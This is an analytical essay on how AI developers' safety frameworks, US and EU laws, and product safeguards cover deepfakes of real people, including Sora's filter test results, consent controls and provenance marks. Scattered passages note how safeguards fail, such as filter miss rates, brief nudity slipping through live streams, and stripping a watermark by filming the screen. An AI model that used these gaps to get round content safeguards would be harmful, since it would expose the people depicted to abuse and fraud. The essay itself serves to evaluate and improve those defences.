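Five months after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released Sora 2, a more capable video generator with sharper realism and synchronised sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on 30 September, has no Preparedness section and does not mention the framework. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised important concerns about likeness, misuse and deception, which are close to the concerns it had classed under persuasion nine months earlier.

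The omission is consistent with version 2. After persuasion was removed, a video generator like Sora 2 was unlikely to reach a threshold in any of the three remaining categories, so the company had no questions left to answer about it under the framework.

Even without the category, OpenAI had protections in place at launch. It did not support text prompts for videos of public figures, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through a consent feature. It also cautioned that specific safeguards might change. These protections were product rules, and the Preparedness Framework would not have prevented OpenAI from relaxing them.

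Persuasion remains in the Sora 2 card only as the name of a content test, "Violative Political Persuasion". OpenAI collected prompts that testers had designed to break its rules, ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and checked whether the product's filters caught the resulting videos. The filters blocked 95.52% of the violating videos in this category, so about one in 22 got through. The test measures the filters and counts a clumsy campaign advert the same as a flawless forgery, so a model could become far more persuasive without its score changing.

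### Google's harmful manipulation level

Eight days before OpenAI published that card, Google, by contrast, announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google said the level built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It kept the level in version 3.1, from April 2026, but still marks it as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

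To reach this level, a model must be able to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, though the definition doesn't list them. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and the additional harm must be severe compared with a world without generative AI.

This last condition fits a chatbot, which could learn over weeks of conversation what worries a user, adjust its arguments and talk the user into a dangerous decision. Someone who watches a forged clip does not interact with the model that made it, so Google's wording is narrower here than OpenAI's 2023 definition, which explicitly included static content.

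Google doesn't say whose interactions count, so a looser reading is possible. A propagandist interacts with a generator while making a clip, and the clip may then change what other people believe. But that change would happen after the interactions rather than during them. Google's general description of the risk is easier to apply to the propagandist because it covers models with "high manipulative capabilities" that people could misuse to cause large-scale harm, with no reference to interaction. However, the capability level triggers Google's response, so its narrower wording matters more in practice.

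Some synthetic footage could still meet the condition. A general-purpose model might use a realistic face and voice to pose as a relative or a bank official, answering whatever the victim says. The victim would then be interacting with the model itself. The case is harder when a criminal chooses the words and uses AI only to change his face.

Google also says it does not demand the most costly protection of the model's weights because it expects harm from manipulation to have a "lower velocity" and thinks social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. That is plausible for a chatbot that gradually shifts opinions, because journalists, researchers and platforms have time to notice, but much less plausible for a fake that appears the night before an election.

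If a model reaches this level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before it can release the model widely. Google's category therefore ties release decisions to a defined level of manipulative ability, which OpenAI stopped doing in 2025. However, most fakes of real people are unlikely to trigger this requirement.

### OpenAI's manipulation category from 2026

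In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a version of the risk in the framework it wrote to meet new legal duties. It describes harmful manipulation there as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. Unlike Google's level, the definition doesn't require the victim to interact with the model.

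OpenAI listed manipulation in one framework a year after saying in another that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. The two documents serve different purposes, and the newer one follows categories that regulators helped set. OpenAI says it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness approach to specific legal obligations, but that approach no longer had a threshold for manipulation.

Manipulation is still the least developed category. For the other three categories, OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability with examples and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

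The document's general rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company judges what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding a safety margin. The rule is weaker for manipulation, which has no tiers, because outsiders have no published standard for checking the company's judgment.

OpenAI argues that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations. A laboratory test can show that a model writes convincing propaganda, but signs of a campaign, like linked accounts, repeated themes and large volumes of posts, appear only when people use the product. Monitoring can also reveal tactics that testers didn't think of.

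The argument is weaker for a fake of one person. A user who makes a single sexual image or forged confession may leave no pattern to detect, and by the time an investigator looks at the account, the file may have spread to places the developer can't see. Filters that check each output before the user receives it are better suited to this harm. They are also system-level measures, but a company can test how well they work before launch, as OpenAI did with Sora 2. A preference for system-level measures therefore doesn't justify skipping tests before release.

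The table applies the definitions to four uses of synthetic footage. The entries are judgments only about whether each use fits the wording. A use that fits would still have to cause enough harm to reach the relevant threshold.

| Use of the footage | OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023 to 2025 | Google's harmful manipulation level | OpenAI's harmful manipulation category, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
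| Someone posts a forged clip of a candidate | Fits, as static content | Poor fit, since viewers don't interact with the model | Fits if the clip is part of a coordinated campaign |
| A criminal wears an executive's face on a live call | Fits, as social engineering | Doubtful, since a human does the talking | Doubtful, since the examples concern public opinion and democracy |
| An AI system poses as a relative and holds the conversation itself | Fits | Fits, if Google treats the context as high-stakes | Doubtful, for the same reason as the live call |
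| Someone shares a sexual image that everyone knows is fake | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

OpenAI could still restore persuasion in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the current text dates from 2023, when persuasion still had thresholds, but the reported reasons for the rewrite don't suggest that the category will return.

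### Is fabricated video more persuasive than text?

The case for testing video generators under a persuasion category would be stronger if video were far more persuasive than text. Experiments suggest that video's advantage is smaller than people tend to assume, although the best-known ones predate today's generators.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, ran two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 72 persuasive clips, mostly about politics. They randomly assigned each participant to watch a video, read a detailed transcript of it or see neither. People who watched the video were more likely to believe that the event had happened than people who read the transcript. But the videos affected attitudes and intended behavior only slightly more than the transcripts did. The clips were not deepfakes, so the experiments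 did not measure the effect of fabrication.

Barari, Lucas and Munger tested fabricated footage in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, which first circulated in 2021. Their 5,750 participants scrolled through a simulated news feed. Some saw a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, while others got the same scandal as a text headline or an audio recording. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal, but the text and audio versions were about as convincing.

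These findings support part of OpenAI's decision. If a written lie about a candidate works about as well as a forged video, a video generator adds less to the risk of political deception than its realism suggests. Whether the findings still hold is uncertain. Better generators have removed many of the visual flaws that gave early deepfakes away, which should make fakes more believable, but viewers who have seen many fakes may have become more suspicious of all video.

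Conversation may matter more to persuasion than the medium does. Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which dialogues with a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories they believed. Unlike a finished clip, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular doubts. This gives Google some reason to focus on interaction when the concern is that people's beliefs will change lastingly.

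But many harms to real people don't require a lasting change. A fraudster's victim only has to believe for a few minutes that the caller is the finance director, and a forged video can ruin someone's reputation if an employer merely thinks the event took place. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video did better than text at making people believe that something happened. Neither experiment involved a live call or a request for money, so they don't measure how much a convincing face and voice add to impersonation fraud.

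## Do the laws behind the frameworks require developers to cover these harms?

The laws that mandate safety frameworks do not clearly require developers to cover synthetic media of real people. California and New York define the risks a framework must address so narrowly that a fake made by a human user falls outside them. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because developers that sign it must consider non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material when they look for risks, though they may conclude that neither qualifies. Other laws cover the images themselves or the tools for making them, and most apply only to sexual content.

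### California and New York

California was the first US state to make frontier safety frameworks compulsory. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, a large developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

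- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A sexual deepfake fails this test regardless of how many victims there are, because a person directs the model and making an intimate image isn't one of the listed acts. Fraud comes closer to meeting it because "theft" includes theft by false pretense. An AI agent that impersonated executives on video calls entirely on its own could qualify, but only if it took more than $1 billion in one incident.

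If a forged video of a chief executive cut a company's market value by billions, that loss would not count either. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) excludes any loss in the value of equity, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the same exemption among the changes to California's bill.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text, and its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney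 general can seek these fines, and injured people cannot sue under the law.

The narrow definition looks deliberate. The California Legislature gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its examples of catastrophic risk, and the state has dealt with sexual deepfakes in separate statutes. But the laws may discourage companies from adding other harms to their frameworks voluntarily. Both states can penalise a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework, so a company that added a threshold for deepfakes would give the attorney general an argument for enforcing it. The company could reply that both statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk only, but a cautious lawyer might still advise putting the deepfake commitment in a usage policy instead.

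### Is a video generator a general-purpose model?

All three regimes apply only to general-purpose models trained with a very large amount of computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations.

| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model |
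| Company size | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the framework duty | No minimum, but simpler rules for small companies |
| Kind of model | Trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks | General-purpose, with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models |
| Could a video generator qualify? | Doubtful | It can count as general-purpose, but it is uncertain whether it poses systemic risk |

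In the two states, the argument depends on "generality of output". A video generator can depict almost anything, but only as video. But Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that the company's video generator Veo 3 could also detect edges, separate objects and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. The more such abilities a video model has, the stronger the case that it is adaptable to many tasks. Computing power is a separate obstacle. Developers of leading video generators rarely publish how much they used, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has passed 10^26 operations.

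EU law is clearer on the first point. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A copyright measure in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) likewise refers to general-purpose models that generate "text, audio, images or video".

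But the framework duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A video generator that passed 10^25 operations would be presumed to qualify, but its developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model can't match the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting would probably sympathise with that argument. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold and urged the Commission to narrow it. Their examples of covered models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is a video generator.

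A developer can also build image generation into its flagship chat model, which is likely to meet all of these conditions. If it does, California and New York require the developer to publish the types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not to assess the danger to people shown in the model's images. In the EU, the developer must look for systemic risks from the whole model, including its images.

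### How the EU code makes developers look for other risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Most large American developers signed it, although xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

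The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A live video call from a fake head of state to a minister could fit this definition, and so could a campaign of forged election clips, but a fake of one private person shown to the people who know her would not. OpenAI took most of the definition of manipulation in its compliance document from this passage.

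The developer must also search for risks beyond these four:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples, which includes illegal or false content and specifically names CSAM and NCII. It also takes into account past incidents, similar models and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has communicated.
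2. It analyses the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.
3. It decides which risks are systemic and adds the four specified ones, whatever the analysis concluded.

For every risk on the final list, the developer then writes scenarios, tests the model in the relevant media, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. If a developer found NCII to be a systemic risk, it would therefore have to make the model's release depend on whether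 that risk was acceptable.

NCII plausibly meets two of the essential characteristics, because a generator with many millions of users can affect fundamental rights across the EU, and other companies can build the model into their own apps. NCII also fits the chapter's secondary characteristics well, because the harm is fast and hard to reverse, it grows with the number of users, and a few people can do a great deal of it.

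It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. A developer could argue that it isn't because free tools already exist, as it could under OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The best models may still be the only ones that can make convincing video with a matching voice, but that argument will weaken as open-weight models improve. Oddly, this legal test makes a harm less likely to qualify as it becomes easier for everyone to cause.

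Outsiders may not learn what a developer decided. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could largely settle the matter by stating whether it regards NCII as a systemic risk, because developers must take its communications into account.

### NCII and CSAM in the drafts of the code

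The final wording was a compromise after months of argument. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025.

In the first draft, the drafters left open how the code should deal with AI-generated CSAM and NCII and asked for comments. In the second, they put both under "additional risks for consideration". Signatories would have committed to consider these risks when looking for further systemic risks, but could have left them out. The drafters listed five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, that a developer always had to treat as systemic.

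The third draft made assessing CSAM, NCII and other fundamental-rights risks optional by moving them to a list for "potential consideration". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the list of compulsory risks no longer included bias, discrimination or harm to privacy, although the AI Act's recitals mention them. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, argued that assessing serious risks to fundamental rights should not be optional.

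The most detailed reply was an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose sixteen signatories included the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer chose to name, and that companies building on the model might get no information about the other risks. They also answered three arguments for the change.

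The drafters had said compliance would be easier if the code resembled the frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse content. This is a strong reply, because a law that copies voluntary frameworks will have the same gaps.

Another argument was that these harms arise in the finished product, so the company that sells it should address them. The signatories answered that the AI Act puts duties on both that company and the model's developer, and that choices in training affect what a model can do. Each side is partly right about image generators, because a developer can make a model worse at producing nude images by removing them from the training data, but filters on prompts and uploads belong to the product. The first argument is weaker when the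 same company builds the model and runs the product, as OpenAI did with Sora.

The third argument was that a systemic risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading and argued that a risk can be significant because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects. They pointed out that legislators who had negotiated the Act had also complained about the draft. However, the Act also says the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach helps to show that a risk has a significant impact, but it doesn't remove that condition.

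The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly met the critics' demands. It requires developers to search for further risks and to draw on a list of examples that includes CSAM and NCII. But it still does not list either among the specified risks, and it keeps the condition about advanced capabilities.

### Laws against the images and the tools

Laws on the content have no computing threshold, so they can apply whether or not a video generator counts as general-purpose. The most relevant to developers is an EU ban on AI systems for making NCII or CSAM, which was added to the AI Act by amendments known as the Digital Omnibus and applies from 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's account of the deal in May 2026, the ban covers companies that market a system for this purpose, companies that market one without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and people who use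 a system to make it. The second group could include any large developer with a general image or video generator. For sexual content, the ban therefore comes close to a legal condition that a developer must meet before releasing a generator, which the frameworks lack. How strict it is will depend on what regulators and courts accept as "reasonable".

The AI Act's labelling duties cover far more content but require much less. Developers of generators must add a machine-readable mark to the output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity, and the rules are lighter for art and satire. Both duties have applied since August 2026, with a short grace period for marking output from generators already on the market by then.

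The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, puts its duties on users and platforms. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, and it expressly covers AI-made "digital forgeries". Threatening to publish one can also be a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Act does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it, and it puts no duties on the generator's developer unless the developer also runs such a platform.

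British law also covers steps before sharing. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 2024 to share a sexual deepfake without consent, and since February 2026 to create one or ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing legislation that the government introduced in 2025 contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying a system made or adapted to produce CSAM. The government chose the same legislation for its promised ban on nudifier tools. An offence worded this way covers someone who adapts an open-weight model for abuse, but probably not the company that published the original.

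Developers have also faced a legal obstacle to testing models for CSAM before release, because producing the material is a crime even to check a safeguard. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), new British legislation will let authorised organisations run such tests under strict conditions. AISI helped to shape the legislation.

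### A fake that isn't sexual

Suppose a man uses a nurse's photograph from a hospital website to generate a video in which she appears to confess to stealing painkillers. He posts it in a neighbourhood group, and her employer suspends her. The clip isn't sexual, nobody loses money directly, and she isn't famous.

| Law | Who has the duty | Does it cover the nurse's case? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | Developer | No |
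| EU safety code | Developer | Only if the developer decides that such fakes are a systemic risk |
| EU ban from December 2026 | Developer and user | No |
| EU labelling duties | Developer, and people who use AI for work | Partly. The file must carry a mark, but the man need not disclose anything |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | User and platform | No |
| British offences on sexual images and tools | User, and makers or suppliers of the tools | No |
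| NO FAKES bill | User, platform and makers of some tools | Yes, if Congress passes it |

The laws on content therefore fill much of the gap for sexual images, at least on paper, but very little of it for this video. In the EU, the developer's only definite duty in her case is to mark the file. That could help her if the platform detects the mark and shows a label, but the man might get around the mark by filming his screen and posting the copy.

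The nurse could sue the man for defamation, and in Europe she could also complain that he misused her personal data. Both require her to find out who he is, and a lawsuit may take years. Neither gives the developer much reason to change its product, since the claim is against the user.

The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025 but which is not law, would help her more. It would give everyone in the United States, famous or not, a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. She could sue the man, and platforms would have to take the clip down after a valid notice. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and satire, but a false confession made to hurt a private person is unlikely to qualify. Tennessee already has a similar law, the ELVIS Act of 2024.

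Even NO FAKES would put little pressure on the maker of a general-purpose generator. The bill's liability for tools is aimed at products primarily designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. A company whose generator can make a replica of anyone, but also makes cartoons, advertisements and landscapes, could argue that its product has a different purpose. The EU's ban on intimate imagery avoids this problem because it depends on whether the developer took reasonable measures to prevent the harm. None of these laws or bills applies that test to non-sexual fakes.

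## What do system cards and usage policies promise, and what do their tests show?

OpenAI's usage policies forbid almost every harmful fake described so far, including the false confession made from a nurse's photograph, but the company's published tests cover much less. In the tests for its two Sora video generators, OpenAI's filters stopped more than 95% of the sexual content that testers tried to make. The company gave no figures for fraud, impersonation or non-sexual misuse of a person's likeness, and it has not said what score would have made it delay a release.

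### What users may not do

For Sora 2, OpenAI banned using another person's likeness without permission, non-consensual intimate imagery, harassment, defamation, impersonation, scams, and anything that sexualises minors. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a 2026 video model, cites a policy that also forbids sexually explicit and misleading uses.

These rules are hard to enforce with software because a filter can recognise nudity in a picture but often can't tell whether the person shown agreed to it or what the user will do with the file. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which could be part of a film or circulate as false news of a real event. It concluded that preventing every misuse of this kind was neither practical nor advisable. The nurse's video raises the same difficulty, because a film student could make a nearly identical clip with an actress who had agreed to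 it.

### Checks before generation

The first safeguard is filtering the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from Sora's training data, and it says it also reduces the amount of personal information in the data for its newer image models. Models trained on filtered data can still make harmful images. When OpenAI tested an image model in April 2026 with prompts written to break its rules, 22% of the resulting images violated its policies before the product's filters acted.

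When a user sends a request, classifiers (models that sort material into categories) check the text and any uploaded files. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the classifier that OpenAI offers to other developers, which takes text and images and returns a score for each kind of harmful content. A company chooses the score at which it blocks a request. A lower limit catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests. For Sora, OpenAI set stricter limits for uploaded images than for text alone.

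At this stage, Sora also used a customised language model to read the prompt and the upload together, since a photograph and an instruction that each look harmless can combine into a harmful request. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words and automatically rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes two methods companies use to find child sexual abuse material in uploads. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it can't recognise new images. Classifiers estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, but they make more mistakes. OpenAI uses tools from the charity Thorn for both and reports confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

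Outsiders have had little information about how well such classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says that there are fewer than five classifiers for new material on the market, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own CSAM image classifier on its *Deployment safety* page.

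### Recognising likenesses and ages

Sora also had a filter for prompts that would show recognisable people in harmful or misleading ways. OpenAI published no accuracy figure for it, although it is the filter most relevant to the nurse.

It did publish figures for a classifier that judged whether an image showed a real child. Sora refused to animate photographs that the classifier put under 18. OpenAI tested it on 4,974 images:

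| What the image showed | Images | Classified as a real child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 |
| Fictitious child, such as a cartoon | 1,050 | 323 |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 |

The classifier caught 97.86% of the realistic children and missed 34, or about one in 47. Most of its false alarms were cartoons and drawings, which OpenAI meant to allow if they weren't sexual. Those errors annoy users but put nobody at risk. (The percentages that OpenAI printed for the two groups of adults seem to be swapped. The counts give 97.37% accuracy for realistic adults and about 99.3% for fictitious ones.)

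OpenAI acknowledged that age classifiers can be racially biased and may underestimate the ages of people from some groups. Adults in those groups would have more of their photographs refused. Misclassifying a child as an adult would be more dangerous, because the child would lose the stricter protection. OpenAI did not break its results down by race.

### Checks on the finished video

OpenAI checked sample frames from the first Sora's videos before users saw them. Its child-safety classifiers examined two frames a second, or about 40 in a 20-second clip, and its filter for deceptive election content examined one a second. If the child-safety classifiers found a violation, OpenAI blocked the entire video.

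Sora 2 also produced sound, so OpenAI added checks on transcripts of the speech and on written descriptions of each scene. It also trained a reasoning model to apply its content policies to the output. A transcript can reveal a threat or a racist speech, but not whose voice is speaking. OpenAI admitted in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that perfect protection for audio was difficult.

These checks assume that the system can finish a video before anyone watches it. A live stream removes that pause. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes how Runway, a maker of video generators, redesigned its checks for this purpose:

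1. Classifiers check the user's request, faster than they would for an ordinary video.
2. While the model streams the video, the system sends frames to a small, fast classifier and stops the stream if it finds a problem.
3. Before the user can download or share the result, a final check looks at the whole video, since a frame that seems harmless alone may not be harmless in context.

The classifier takes less than half a second on average, so a user may briefly see forbidden content. In Runway's tests, the first check blocked most of the worst requests, but borderline requests sometimes produced brief nudity before the stream stopped. McDowell does not report catch rates.

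This design works better against sexual fakes than against live impersonation. The final check can still keep a sexual video from leaving the platform. But in a fraudulent video call, the victim would be watching during the stream, and a nudity filter would not flag a face talking about a bank transfer.

### Consent controls

Software can't detect whether someone has consented to the use of their likeness, so some products ask them. Sora 2 had a feature called cameo, later renamed characters, which let people register their own face and voice. They could choose who was allowed to use their likeness, withdraw permission, and see and delete any video that included them, including other users' unpublished drafts. Google takes a similar approach to avatars in Gemini Omni. According to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, users must record themselves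 speaking a series of numbers, which makes it harder to register someone else from a photograph.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it restricted uploads of photorealistic people. In March 2026, a month before it withdrew Sora, it added a weaker form of consent by letting users turn uploaded photographs of friends and relatives into videos after attesting that the people shown had agreed. To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters, and it always added a watermark when users shared them.

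An attestation gives the company grounds to close the account of someone who lied, but the person in the photograph has no say. The nurse would never learn that someone had attested on her behalf. OpenAI described no way for people in uploaded photographs to see or delete the results, although people registered as characters could do both. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found a similar weakness in voice cloning in 2025. Four of the six services it examined had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had consented.

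### Provenance marks

If a fake gets past the filters, a mark may still show where it came from. OpenAI has used four methods, which fail in different ways:

| Method | How it works | Who can check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | A signed record in the file names the tool that made it | Anyone with software that reads the record | Many platforms discard metadata when they process an upload |
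| Visible watermark | A logo appears on the picture, often moving | Any viewer | The developer decides which files carry it |
| Invisible watermark | Small changes to the image form a pattern that software can detect | Anyone with access to the right detector | It identifies only files from generators that use it |
| Internal search | OpenAI compares a file with its products' output | OpenAI's staff | Victims and journalists can't run the search themselves |

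The visible watermark has depended on commercial choices. OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download videos without it because artists had said it interfered with their work. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) states that every output had a visible watermark when Sora 2 came out. By March 2026, the company was saying that "many outputs" carried the moving watermark.

Invisible watermarks have become more common. OpenAI adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for the image generator it released in September 2026, as a backup to the metadata. Google puts SynthID in every Gemini Omni video and lets people check for it in the Gemini app, Search and Chrome. A shared watermark is more useful than a private one because one detector can check several companies' files.

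A mark helps viewers only if the platform where they see the file reads it and tells them. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms and reported that only YouTube told users it wasn't real. This suggests that attaching a mark was not enough at the time, but the test used one video and measured what platforms disclosed, so it can't show how often each mark survives sharing.

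The lack of a mark proves nothing either, since many generators don't add one. Platforms can look for unmarked fakes with detectors that search for traces of AI generation. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them commercial, on 14,000 images from seven downloadable models: two diffusion models and five newer systems that handle both language and images. The detectors did worse on the newer systems' images. Retraining helped, but a detector retrained on one system's images improved little on another's.

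### Reports and human review

Sora users could report videos, profiles, comments, messages and characters. OpenAI also used automated searches to find patterns of misuse, and human reviewers concentrated on the most harmful cases. It could remove videos or penalise users, who could then give their side.

At this stage, a reviewer can consider context that a filter lacks. If the nurse reported the video, the reviewer could learn that she had never agreed to it. But she would have to find the video first, and OpenAI could delete only the copy on its own service, not the one in the neighbourhood group.

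### The first Sora's tests

OpenAI tested Sora's filters with prompts from early users, prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, and artificial examples written by GPT-4. The test for nudity and suggestive content had about 200 samples that violated the rules. Checks on prompts and uploads caught 97.25% of them, and the complete set of safeguards, which also checks outputs, caught 97.59%. About five samples got through, and the output checks made little difference in this test.

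If five of 200 samples got through, the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to almost 6%, because the sample is so small. It is also too small to reveal a rare weakness.

The filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of forbidden requests in a set of roughly 500. About one in nine of the requests it flagged was harmless. A language model wrote all the test requests, and they may not resemble those of a determined propagandist.

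Before Sora's release, external testers in nine countries used it to make more than 15,000 videos and images between September and December 2024. They found gaps in the filters for sexual content and for uploaded photographs, and OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI probably learned more from this testing than from the percentages, because the testers could change tactics when a filter stopped them.

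### Sora 2's tests

OpenAI used thousands of adversarial prompts, written to get forbidden content, to test whether Sora 2's filters could catch videos from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It also measured how many harmless videos the filters let through, which matters because a filter that blocks everything would catch every violating video.

The table converts the published percentages into errors per 10,000.

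| Category | Violating videos blocked | Missed per 10,000 | Harmless videos allowed | Wrongly blocked per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.40% | 160 | 97.60% | 240 |
| Sexual content without a likeness | 96.04% | 396 | 96.20% | 380 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 30 | 94.60% | 540 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 490 | 97.00% | 300 |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 448 | 98.67% | 133 |
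| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 318 | 99.11% | 89 |

The filters did better on sexual content that used a real person's likeness than on other sexual content. OpenAI said it applied extra safeguards to videos of real people. A stricter limit alone should also have blocked more harmless videos in that category, but the filters blocked fewer. Either the extra safeguards were more accurate or these cases were easier to judge. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts in each row, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

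The 160 misses refer to 10,000 comparable adversarial attempts. They do not mean that 160 of every 10,000 ordinary Sora videos were sexual deepfakes, because nearly all ordinary users ask for something else. Even among people who wanted to abuse Sora, the real rate could have been lower, because the test measured the filters on finished videos and a prompt check in the product might have stopped the request earlier. It could also have been higher, because the test used a fixed collection of prompts, whereas an abuser can keep trying. It is therefore important to close such accounts quickly.

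The table has no row for fraud, impersonation or non-sexual misuse of a likeness, although OpenAI's usage policy bans all three. OpenAI said it had classifiers for output that could serve "certain fraudulent purposes" but published no score for them. A fair test for the nurse's case would be hard to build, since the same footage may be harmless with consent. Impersonation of a named executive is easier to define, and OpenAI could have tested whether the filters stopped it.

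Child sexual abuse material has no row either, probably in part because of the legal limits on testing for it.

Neither Sora card states a pass mark, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed Sora 2 if its filters had stopped only 90% of sexual content using a person's likeness.

### The 2026 image cards

OpenAI has since published more detailed tests of ChatGPT's image generator in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026). The company generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged each image ten times. The consensus of those judgments was that 685 images broke the rules. The check on images caught 598 of these, and the check on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27.

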